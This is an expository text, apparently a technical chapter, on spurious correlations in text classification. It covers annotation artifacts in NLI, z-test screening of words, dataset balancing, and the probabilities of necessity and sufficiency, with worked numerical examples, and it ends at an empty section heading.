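A link between part of the text and the label Y means that this part influences the label if the corpus is causal, and that the label influences this part if the corpus is anti-causal.

| Part of the text | Y = helpful votes, Z = sentiment (causal) | Y = star rating, Z = genre (anti-causal) |
|---|---|---|
| Z-free | facts about a shoe's fit | "a waste of two hours" |
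| Y-free | "great" rather than "bad" | "spaceship" |
| Shared | the extra detail that enthusiasts write | "Adam Sandler", if his comedies are good and his other films bad |

These divisions are assumptions about the world. If shoppers find angry reviews more helpful, "great" and "bad" belong to the shared part.

The split leads to a precise statement of what "should not affect the prediction" means. Let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

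f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z.

In words, the prediction for each text would have been the same whatever value Z had taken. Equal average predictions for comedies and horror films don't guarantee this, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. Veitch and colleagues show that a predictor has this property exactly when it depends only on the Z-free part. Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′), so training penalties can only enforce independences that follow from the property.

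Invariance has a price, because the predictor also has to give up the shared part. If enthusiasts write more detailed reviews and shoppers value the detail, a predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment can't use that detail, even though it would be informative on every website. The loss is zero when the association between Y and Z is purely spurious in Veitch and colleagues' sense, that is, when

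P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z-free part, Z).

Once we know the sentiment and the facts about the shoe, we learn nothing more about the votes from the remaining words. This is true if sentiment changes only adjectives that voters ignore, but not if it also changes the amount of detail.

In the anti-causal example, the shared part of the text also creates an association between genre and rating. Both influence whether "Adam Sandler" appears in a review, so the name is their common effect. Among reviews that mention him, a good rating is more likely if the film is a comedy, even if genre and rating are independent across all reviews. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether to call this dependence spurious. Someone who wants to predict ratings as accurately as possible for a fixed catalogue of films may want to use it.

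### Confounding, selection and features that the label generates

An association between Y and Z that doesn't pass through the shared part can arise in three ways. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish the same three in their experiments.

| Origin | Graph | Example | What would remove the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder U | Z ← U → Y | books get more positive reviews, and book buyers click "helpful" more often | comparing reviews of the same type of product |
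| Selection S | Z → S ← Y, with only S = 1 in the corpus | the corpus leaves out films with few reviews | adding the missing films |
| Feature generated by the label | Y → Z | a site prints "Recommended" above every five-star review | printing it above reviews chosen at random |

The word "Recommended" predicts the label well as long as the site keeps its policy, and it doesn't affect anyone's opinion of the product. This example is hypothetical, but Grunenwald and colleagues built something close to it. They planted a token that agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half and none of the test texts.

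For selection, Veitch and colleagues imagine a corpus restricted to films with at least 100 reviews, a number that horror films reach only if they are excellent. To put numbers on this, take 1,000 films, of which half are horror films, and suppose that half of each genre is excellent. Genre and quality are then independent. The corpus keeps all the other films but only the excellent horror films:

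| Genre | Excellent | Not excellent | Share excellent in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 250 kept | 250 left out | 100% |
| Other | 250 kept | 250 kept | 50% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of excellence among the films in the corpus is

P(excellent | genre, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | excellent, genre) × P(excellent | genre) / P(S = 1 | genre).

For horror this is 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and for the other films it is 1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. A classifier trained on this corpus can learn to label a film good whenever "haunted" appears. If it is later applied to all the films, it will mislabel half of the horror films.

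The formula also shows that selection does no harm when the probability of inclusion is the product of one factor that depends on genre and another that depends on quality. The genre factor then cancels, and genre and quality remain independent. This would happen if, for instance, the compilers dropped half the horror films at random and then, separately, a third of the mediocre films. If the compilers had kept a known fraction of the mediocre horror films, a researcher could undo the selection by giving those films more weight, but this is impossible here because the corpus contains none.

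### Negation in natural language inference

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, asked how well one could guess the labels in SNLI and MNLI without seeing the premise. They trained a simple classifier, which used only words, word pairs and, for MNLI, short strings of characters, on the hypotheses alone:

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Always guessing the most frequent label |
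|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that succeeds with only the hypothesis must be using patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. They traced some of these artifacts to the example in the SNLI guidelines, in which "There are animals outdoors" follows from a sentence about two dogs in a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, while "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" occurs in SNLI only with the label "contradiction".

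The direct effect of "not" on a reader's label is therefore mixed with an association that the writing instruction creates. A simplified corpus of 1,000 pairs without neutral ones shows how the two add up. Each hypothesis, with any "not" taken out, is either true or false given the premise:

| Instruction | Hypothesis without "not" | Contains "not" | Pairs | Reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
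| Contradict | true | yes | 100 | contradiction |
| Contradict | false | no | 400 | contradiction |
| Entail | true | no | 490 | entailment |
| Entail | false | yes | 10 | entailment |

Of the 110 hypotheses with "not", 91% are contradictions, compared with 45% of the other 890, a gap of 46 percentage points. Adding "not" to every hypothesis would make the 590 with a true statement contradictions, while removing it everywhere would leave the 410 with a false statement as contradictions. The average effect of "not" is therefore 18 points (59% minus 41%). The other 28 come from the path "not" ← instruction → rest of the hypothesis → label, since people told to contradict are much more likely to negate something true than people told to entail are to negate something false. A hypothesis-only classifier benefits from all 46 points. A classifier that reads both sentences needs only the rule that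 "not" reverses the label, which holds for every pair.

In unchecked pairs, the recorded label is the relation the worker was told to write. Suppose the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker told to contradict it writes "The woman is not married". A reader would call the pair neutral, but the corpus records a contradiction. The instruction affects both the word and the label, which adds the path "not" ← instruction → label.

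Veitch and colleagues treat MNLI as anti-causal for this reason, with Z as the writer's intention to use negation, and this fairly describes how the training pairs came about. But a model that was fully invariant to this Z would be bad at inference, because adding "not" to a hypothesis usually changes the label it deserves. So the aim has to be removing the 28 points while keeping the reversal.

Filtering the corpus does not achieve this. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a new artifact. In the simplified corpus, removing the 100 negated contradictions leaves "not" only in entailments. The filter is a form of selection because it depends on both the word and the label.

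Gururangan and colleagues also tested three of the best models of the time on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The strongest model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on all of SNLI to 72.7% on these pairs. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That is fair, but 72.7% on pairs where the hypothesis tends to be misleading means that the model made considerable use of the premise.

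The mechanism is not specific to crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A BERT classifier correctly predicted the label from the hypothesis alone for 86% to 96% of the resulting pairs, compared with 72% for SNLI. Of Mistral's hypotheses containing "not", 94% were contradictions. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict what the people in the premise were doing. Crowdworkers and language models produced similar patterns under the same instructions, so the instructions are the most likely cause, although SNLI may also have been in the models' training data.

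*SEA-NLI* (2026) concludes that its newer corpus, on Southeast Asian culture, is robust against simple artifacts, because two language models reached F1 scores of only 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33% expected from random guessing. These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because "neutral" is a sensible answer to every item when the premise is missing, and giving that answer every time yields an average F1 of just 17% on balanced classes. A stricter test is to train a classifier on the corpus's own hypotheses, as Gururangan and colleagues did, because it can then learn whatever give-away words the corpus has.

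### What to ask about a corpus

Most of what decides the graph is knowledge about how people made the corpus:

- Did the text or the label exist first, and did the person who produced the second one see the first?
- Does the label come from the writer, from readers, or from an instruction to the writer? Did anyone check it?
- What did the labeller know that the classifier will not see, such as the film or the rest of a shortened review?
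- Which texts did the compilers leave out, and did that depend on the label?
- Did they pool several sources, and do these differ in both wording and labels?

Without such answers, the counts of a word and a label can't show which way the arrows point or where the association comes from. In the film corpus from the two sites, the site explains why "Titanic" occurs in 68% of positive and 32% of negative reviews. But the counts would be the same if the word itself made readers more favourable, or if the site's software added it to those shares of positive and negative reviews. They would also be the same if the compilers had started with 340 reviews in each of the four combinations of word and label, then discarded 180 positive reviews without the word and 180 negative reviews with it. Putting "Titanic" into every review would make 68% of them positive if the word acts on the label. In the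 other three cases, half of the reviews would be positive, counting any that the compilers discarded.

More data can help in special cases. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider examples from several sources, with a record of every attribute that should not matter. They assume that all the attributes associated with the label are associated with it in the same way. If the label is independent of the source given these attributes, the association comes from selection. If the label depends on the source given the attributes, but the input is independent of the source given the attributes and the label, the label generates the attributes. Otherwise there is a confounder.

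These tests fail when the sources also differ in the content that determines the label, for example because one site covers better films. Kaur and colleagues state that observed data then can't distinguish the three cases, so someone has to supply the answer. They also prove that no single independence constraint is right for all three, so a wrong guess about where the association comes from can lead to the wrong training method.

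Researchers can learn how the word affects readers by having them label edited copies of the reviews. But this can't show whether a reviewer chose the stars before writing, or which films the compilers dropped, so for an old corpus without documentation these parts of the graph remain assumptions.

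## Screening words by their correlation with the label

Counts of words and labels can't determine the causal graph, but they are easy to compute, and nobody can work out the causal role of tens of thousands of words one at a time. A common first step is therefore to rank words by how strongly they correlate with each label and inspect the top of the list. How to use the list depends on what a correlation between a single word and a label means. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the most radical view, that every such correlation in language understanding is spurious.

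### Why "amazing" might count as spurious

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so all the information has to lie in how the features combine. With two labels, P(Y = 1 | Xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every word Xᵢ.

Gardner and colleagues argue that although "amazing" is correlated with positive film reviews, a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark. The correlation comes from how often reviewers use the word in each way, which is a fact about reviewers rather than about English. Most researchers already accept this reasoning for NLI, since hardly anyone thinks that "cat" in a hypothesis should suggest a contradiction. Gardner and colleagues extend it to tasks like sentiment analysis, where it is less intuitive.

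They concede that someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately should use "amazing". Their claim is about data meant to teach or test an understanding of language. They also allow an exception in a footnote. In a corpus of parsed English, they looked at whether a phrase belongs to the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, as in "have a copy of the book". They say this correlation is not an artifact, because grammar nearly determines the answer. That seems right, but they had to use their knowledge of English to decide it, because the counts alone could not.

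Other researchers use the term more narrowly. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three definitions of a spurious correlation in the literature, which disagree about "amazing":

| A correlation is spurious if | "cat" and contradiction in SNLI | "amazing" and positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| there is no good reason for it | yes | no |
| it fails in new contexts | yes, if other corpora lack it | yes, if the new texts contain much negation or sarcasm |
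| it links any single word to a label | yes | yes |

The last row is Gardner and colleagues' definition. Ravuru and Srivastava define artifacts in data similarly, as any attributes that change the probability of a label.

### How biased sampling produces a correlation

In Gardner and colleagues' model of dataset creation, a person draws an example from an unbiased distribution, in which a fraction f of the examples contain a given word and half of those are positive. If the example contains the word and is negative, the person discards it with probability r and draws another. Otherwise the person keeps it.

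Let a be the probability that the example finally kept contains the word and is positive. Either the first draw is of this kind, with probability f/2, or the person discards the first draw, with probability fr/2, and is back at the beginning:

a = f/2 + (fr/2) × a, so a = f / (2 − fr)

Let b be the probability that the example finally kept contains the word, whatever its label. By the same reasoning,

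b = f/2 + (f/2)(1 − r) + (fr/2) × b, so b = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

The probability of a positive label given the word in the biased data is a/b:

P(y | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

The word's frequency f cancels, so it has no effect. The result is 0.5 when r = 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1.

Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation to the outcome of many kinds of bias, not as a description of how people write or collect texts. For example, in the film corpus from two sites, 68% of the reviews that mention "Titanic" are positive, which corresponds to r = 0.53, even though nobody discarded any reviews.

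In a dataset with n occurrences of the word, the observed share of positive labels p̂ will vary around 1/(2 − r). Each occurrence is either positive or not, so the variance is the binomial one, p(1 − p)/n:

Var(p̂) = [1/(2 − r)] × [(1 − r)/(2 − r)] / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

The paper's formula, ((1 − r)/(2 − r)²)² / n, has one square too many. For r = 0 it gives 1/(16n) instead of 1/(4n). This error doesn't affect the result for P(y | x) or the test below.

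As n grows, the variance shrinks but the expected share stays the same, so collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove the bias. Adding annotators helps if their biases differ. For example, if half of them tend to discard negative examples containing the word and the other half tend to discard positive ones, the biases cancel. This doesn't happen when all the annotators have read the same instructions, as with the SNLI guidelines.

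### The z-test

To decide whether a word's share of a label differs from the unbiased share p₀ by more than chance, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5, and a word with bias r has an expected z of about √n × r/(2 − r). For r = 0.1, the expected share is 1/1.9 = 0.526. An expected z of 5 requires √n = 5 × 1.9/0.1 = 95, or about 9,000 occurrences of the word.

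| r | Expected share of positive labels | Occurrences needed for an expected z of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 225 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 9,025 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 990,025 |

At these points, a word has an even chance of passing because its observed share may fall on either side of the expected one. With r = 0.1, the word needs about 13,000 occurrences to pass five times out of six.

Gardner and colleagues use a threshold of about 5. They test about 28,000 words at a significance level of 1%, so without a correction about 280 unbiased words would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to z = 4.96.

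A word can have a high z because it correlates strongly with the label or just because it is common. In a large enough corpus, almost every word will pass the significance test, including words that are nearly useless for prediction. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole corpus, although the writers and the instructions were the same.

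The choice of p₀ can also change the sign of z. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews in which writers like to say "not bad", 75% of all reviews are positive, but only 63% of the 190 reviews with "not" are. The word therefore looks like a sign of a positive review when p₀ is 50% (z = 3.6) and of a negative one when p₀ is 75% (z = −3.8). The label's overall share is the more sensible choice in an unbalanced corpus, and Eisenstein notes that the definition of a competency problem can be restated in terms of independence without affecting the argument. With either value of p₀, "not" stays below the threshold even though it reverses the label of every review that contains it, while "Titanic" exceeds the threshold in the film corpus (z = 8.0) without affecting any label.

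### What the screen finds

Gardner and colleagues ran the z-test on SNLI with p₀ = 1/3 and found many more significant words than earlier screens had. Those screens mostly used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log[P(label | word)/P(label)]. When the labels are equally common, PMI ranks words by P(label | word) alone. A word that occurs once then gets the same top score as a word that occurs a thousand times, always with the same label, so researchers had to choose a minimum frequency by hand. The z-test needs no such cutoff. For the neutral label, it ranks "for" and "to" highest.

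Whether words like these belong on the list is a matter of dispute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* treats very common phrases as noise and proposes a measure that ranks them lower:

LF-LMI = log(number of times the phrase occurs with the label) × log[P(label | phrase)/P(label)]

The paper gives counts for two-word phrases in SNLI, from which one can work out how the three measures rank them as signs of contradiction:

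| Phrase | Occurrences | Contradictions | PMI | z | LF-LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 60 | 8.3 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 68 | 7.8 |
| "nobody has" | 340 | 100% | 1.10 | 26 | 6.5 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 33 | 2.2 |

The z-test ranks "in the" above "nobody has" because a slight excess of one label across 33,000 cases is harder to explain by chance than the same label in all 340 cases. LF-LMI's ranking is more useful for finding examples to rewrite, as that paper does, but "in the" also matters when testing whether the corpus departs from a competency problem.

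Gardner and colleagues argue that even slight correlations affect models. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, counting only words that occur at least 20 times. They then gave a trained model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. RTE, which appears in the results, is an older NLI dataset with about a hundredth of the data.

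| Dataset and model | Label | Extra probability of the label for high-z words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ALBERT | entailment | +14.7 points |
| SNLI, ALBERT | neutral | +7.9 points |
| SNLI, ALBERT | contradiction | +12.5 points |
| RTE, RoBERTa | entailment | +2.2 points |

So the models have learned the correlations. It is less clear that this is harmful, because a pair containing only one word has no correct label, so the word's usual label is a sensible guess. A model that classified full pairs perfectly could give the same results. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the words differently in context. They attribute the small shift on RTE to the dataset's size, which is plausible, but they also used a different model for RTE.

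Words correlate more strongly with labels in more recent corpora, which were written by language models. Proebsting and Poliak listed the words that appear with the same label at least 80% of the time and ordered them by frequency. In Mistral's hypotheses, "There" occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments. In Llama's, "Someone" occurs 4,092 times, practically always in neutral hypotheses. The prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis contains "Someone", and Proebsting and Poliak suspect that copying from the prompt explains "There" as well. Using only ten well-chosen words, a simple classifier got more than 60% of the labels right in each of the three generated corpora but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

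Some researchers use the screen to clean a corpus. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) introduced z-filtering, which applies the competency assumption while building a new dataset in batches. At each step it computes z for each feature from the examples kept so far, then rejects any new example that contains one of the top-scoring features for its label. The features include all single words and two-word phrases, which Wu and colleagues describe as independent of the task.

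Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *FinNLI*, applied z-filtering to hypotheses that Llama 3.1 had written about sentences from company reports and earnings calls. The highest z fell from 94.7 to 35.2, so clear correlations remained. Before filtering, "flu" and "actors" both had a z of about 58 for the neutral label. They are surely fragments of "influence" and "factors", which had almost the same scores. The highest score belonged to "may", also for neutral, but filtering on this word is harder to justify. "Costs may rise" makes a weaker claim than "costs will rise", so a premise can entail the first without entailing the second, and a good classifier has to take "may" into account.

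### Pizza, sushi and two ways to be misled

Eisenstein examines Gardner and colleagues' claim with a small probabilistic grammar for sentences like "The pizza was not too greasy". The grammar begins by choosing a dish and a verdict:

| Dish | Positive verdict | Negative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

It then chooses how to express the verdict:

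| Verdict | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | "was delicious", probability β+ | "wasn't disappointing", probability 1 − β+ |
| negative | "was disappointing", probability β− | "wasn't delicious", probability 1 − β− |

The parameter α, between −1 and 1, measures how much better reviewers like pizza than sushi. β+ and β− are the probabilities that they avoid negation in positive and negative reviews. The label depends only on the verb and the adjective. If readers always recover the verdict, then

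P(positive | "pizza") = (1 + α)/2

P(positive | negated verb) = (1 − β+) / (2 − β+ − β−)

P(positive | favourable adjective) = β+ / (1 + β+ − β−)

"Pizza" is uninformative only if α = 0, the negated verb only if β+ = β−, and the adjective only if β+ = 1 − β−. All three conditions hold only when α = 0 and β+ = β− = 1/2.

Take 10,000 such reviews with α = 0.4 and β+ = β− = 0.9, so that reviewers prefer pizza and use negation 10% of the time:

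| Feature | Reviews with it | Positive | z | Label if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 5,000 | 70% | 28 | stays the same |
| negated verb | 1,000 | 50% | 0 | always reverses |
| favourable adjective | 5,000 | 90% | 57 | always reverses |

Screening by correlation can therefore select a word that never affects the label and miss one that always does. More data wouldn't help, because it would raise the score of "pizza" while leaving the expected score of the negated verb at zero. Ranking words by the size of their correlation wouldn't help either, because if α were 0.9, 95% of the pizza reviews would be positive and "pizza" would outrank the adjective.

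The "good"/"not" example, in which the two words occur independently, gives the same result if P("good") = 0.5. Half of the reviews that contain "not" are then positive, as are half of those that don't, although deleting "not" reverses the label of every review that contains it. "Good" remains correlated with the label unless "not" occurs in exactly half of the reviews.

Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues blame such correlations too narrowly on the biases of the people who make datasets. Reviewers who write "was delicious" more often than "wasn't disappointing" are not biased in any ordinary sense, but this habit alone makes "delicious" informative about the label. A realistic grammar has far more rules than this one, and each adds conditions that the data would have to meet to be a competency problem, so natural text will practically never be one.

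Gardner and colleagues' concern still applies to "delicious". If half of all reviews began to use negation, the share of positive labels among reviews containing the word would fall from 90% to 50%, and a classifier that relied on the word alone would do no better than chance. But its mistake would be ignoring the verb, which it could correct by reading the two words together. No other words in the sentence would make "pizza" a reason to change the label. Joshi and colleagues similarly reply to Gardner and colleagues that a model should depend on a word like "not", and goes wrong only if it neglects the other words that the label also depends on.

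### Should one remove every correlation?

If every single-word correlation is spurious, the obvious remedy is to add or remove examples until none is left. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this doesn't work, and that it would be a bad idea even if it did. They begin with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| "very good" | positive |
| "very bad" | negative |
| "not good" | negative |
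| "not bad" | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the data are balanced, but a model can still get all four texts right by memorising the word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will be wrong about "not very good" and have no basis for labelling "good" alone. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too. But then "not good" would have to be positive as often as negative, and the model could learn nothing from these texts. More generally, if the longest text has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful intermediate level of balancing and whether any procedure could find it.

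They see the history of the field as an arms race between filters and models. Dataset makers often remove the examples that an existing model finds easy, and a stronger model soon solves the rest. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, accuracy rose from 47% for the first models to 93%. This gives their view only limited support, because the later models may simply have had more common sense.

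Their case against balancing as a goal is more convincing. Texts leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who learns only that someone got one will assume that they were pleased. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, but a model trained on data in which gifts appear equally often with joy and disappointment would not learn this reasonable default. Similarly, a review that reads, in full, "An amazing two hours" might be sarcastic, but "positive" is clearly the better guess.

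This argument is mainly about training data, and one can accept it and still want a balanced test set, since a model can do well on an unbalanced one without using the context. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves grant that balancing reduces some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, where they don't want models to have a default. It is also possible to balance only some words. Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing suits words like "Titanic", which would be independent of the label without the confounder, but not words like "not".

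Balancing thousands of features at once can discard most of a dataset and lower accuracy. When Wu and colleagues filtered SNLI by z-score without adding new examples, 127,000 of 549,000 pairs remained, and a BERT model's accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.5% to 84.9%, though some of that loss must come from having less data.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models abstain. In their example, a RoBERTa sentiment classifier labeled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence. This was presumably because of "great" and "surprise", though a reader can't tell whether the surprise was pleasant. They present the example as an illustration, not as evidence of how common the problem is.

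### Sorting the candidates

A screen is best used to produce a list of candidates. The z-test finds words whose correlation with a label is unlikely to be chance, and the share p̂ shows how strong that correlation is, so it is worth looking at both. Checking the candidates on data held back from the screen removes more accidents, and Ravuru and Srivastava build this step into an automated version in which a language model proposes the patterns. Someone who knows the task and how the corpus came about then has to sort what is left:

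| Candidate | Label | z | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic", film corpus | positive | 8.0 | fans mention the film more and are more generous |
| "flu", FinNLI | neutral | 58.1 | fragment of "influence" |
| "may", FinNLI | neutral | 94.7 | Llama's habits, but the word also weakens the claim |
| "nobody", SNLI | contradiction | 68.4 | writers negate the premise, but the word also changes the meaning |
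| "sleeping", SNLI | contradiction | 92.9 | an easy way to contradict a caption about an activity |

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that are correlated with the label but, according to a plausible causal model, don't affect it. "Titanic" is one such word. "Sleeping" is a standard example of an annotation artifact, but it can affect the label. If the premise describes a dog running across a field, "The dog is sleeping" is a contradiction because of that word, and changing it to "moving" turns the pair into an entailment.

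The list will also omit words that matter. If writers use a negation equally often in positive and negative texts, it has no correlation with the label, so researchers have to add it from their knowledge of the language. A word like "Titanic" can go with praise in reviews of romances and with criticism in reviews of thrillers, so that the two correlations cancel across the corpus. A screen of single words would miss it, but a classifier that takes the whole review as input could still use it.

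## Judging whether a word is necessary or sufficient for the label

Someone who knows the corpus can easily tell that "Titanic" and "flu" don't affect the label. "Nobody" and "may" are harder to judge because they change the label in some texts but not in others. For such words, it helps to ask separately how often the label would change if the word were removed, and how often adding the word would produce the label. Joshi and colleagues sort features by these two measures, which the theory of causation calls the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency.

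### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

Judea Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999) begins with lawsuits, in which a court has to decide how probable it is that the damage would not have occurred without the defendant's action, given that both occurred. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity (PN). The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the action would have produced the damage, given that neither occurred.

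A cause can have a probability of necessity (PN) of 0 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1. In one of Pearl's examples, two riflemen who never miss shoot a prisoner when their captain gives the signal. The first man's shot was not necessary for the death, since the second man's was enough (PN = 0). But if the captain had given no signal and the first man had fired anyway, the prisoner would have died (PS = 1). Oxygen is the opposite case, because it is necessary for a fire but usually doesn't start one on its own.

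Wang and Jordan apply both probabilities to features of data, using photographs of dogs as an example. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog produces the label "dog", but adding grass does not, even though dogs and grass often appear together. They therefore use PS to measure how far a feature is from being spurious. They use PN to measure efficiency, meaning the absence of redundant parts. The feature "dog's face and four legs" is inefficient because removing one leg removes the feature but leaves a dog.

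Other papers have used the same pair of probabilities for text. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) uses them to choose the words that best explain a label, and *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) uses them to decide which of a classifier's internal features should get a large weight.

### The definitions for a word in a text

Joshi and colleagues define both probabilities for a single text first. Let xᵢ be the word, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text, and Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) the counterfactual label the text would have had with xᵢ in it. Then

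PN(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y)

PN is the probability that a text that contains the word and has the label y would have had a different label if another word had been in that word's place.

The result depends on which other words we consider. The definition averages over them:

P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ)) = Σ P(Y(Xᵢ = x′)) × P(x′ | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ), summed over all other words x′

A likely replacement gets more weight than an unlikely one. Joshi and colleagues intend the replacement to be a random word that fits the context, such as the film title "Ip Man" in place of "Titanic". The probability of x′ should then also depend on the rest of the text, but their formula omits this dependence.

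The probability of sufficiency starts from a text that has neither the word nor the label:

PS(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y)

In words, PS is the probability that such a text would get the label y if we put the word in.

To describe a word in general, one averages over contexts:

PN(xᵢ, y) = Σ PN(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) × P(x₋ᵢ | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

PS(xᵢ, y) = Σ PS(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) × P(x₋ᵢ | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

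The average probability of necessity (PN) is the share of texts with both the word and the label that would lose the label if another word replaced this one. The average probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of texts with neither that would gain the label if they contained the word. Texts with only the word or only the label count towards neither average.

The label in these formulas has to be one that a reader gives, since a reviewer's own star rating doesn't respond to edits.

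### Spuriousness and the grid of features

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature for a label as 1 − PS, and call the feature spurious if this is greater than zero. They admit that the definition may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any word. In practice they would accept a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high. Taken literally, the definition leads to nearly the same verdict as Gardner and colleagues' view that every single-word correlation is spurious. The difference is that PN then divides the spurious features into two kinds:

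| | Low PS | High PS |
|---|---|---|
| Low PN | irrelevant: a director's name | "the movie is brilliant", in a review with other praise |
| High PN | necessary: "not", word overlap in NLI | "the movie is brilliant", as the only verdict |

A director's name is irrelevant to sentiment. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive if another director's name replaces Spielberg's, so the name's probability of necessity (PN) is close to zero. Adding "Spielberg" to a negative review doesn't make it positive, so its probability of sufficiency (PS) is also close to zero.

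"Not" has a high probability of necessity (PN) for contradiction. If the premise states that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. A reader who sees only "The differential will ___ grow" can't tell what the label is. But "not" isn't always necessary. If the premise describes a happy woman and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking, "This will not work!", "angrily" makes the pair a contradiction with or without "not". The probability of sufficiency (PS) is lower because adding "not" to many hypotheses doesn't make them contradict the premise.

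Joshi and colleagues give "the movie is brilliant" as an example of a feature with high PS, since adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. A high PS is less certain if the only labels are positive and negative, because PS then concerns negative reviews, and adding one sentence of praise to a page of complaints won't make the review positive. The sentence's PN depends on the rest of the review. If the next sentence praises the acting, the review stays positive when "the movie is brilliant" is removed, just as the prisoner dies without the first rifleman's shot.

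### Word overlap, the doctor and the actor

Word overlap is harder to place because it is a property of a whole pair of sentences. Joshi and colleagues take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis and entails it. They then reduce the overlap in four ways:

| Edited hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
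| "The teacher paid the doctor" | neutral |
| "The actor liked the doctor" | neutral |
| "The actor paid the guard" | neutral |
| "An actor paid the doctor" | entailment |

If the four edits were equally likely, PN would be 0.75. A random replacement is more likely to change the meaning than to preserve it, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment. They consider it insufficient because many pairs with high overlap, including half of those in HANS, have a different label.

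The example shows that the words of the hypothesis affect the label, but not that their overlap with the premise does. The premise also entails "The physician received money from a performer", which shares only the word "the" with it, and replacing "physician" with "guard" again makes the pair neutral. Almost any content word in an entailed hypothesis has a high PN, whether or not it also occurs in the premise.

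Only the fourth edit reduces the overlap and leaves the meaning essentially unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava accept only edits of this kind, and use a second language model to check that the relation between the two sentences is unchanged. With such edits, the PN of overlap would be zero by construction. For a feature like overlap, then, PN depends at least as much on how the replacements are chosen as on the feature, so any estimate should come with a description of the edits.

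### Estimating PN with replacements and human labels

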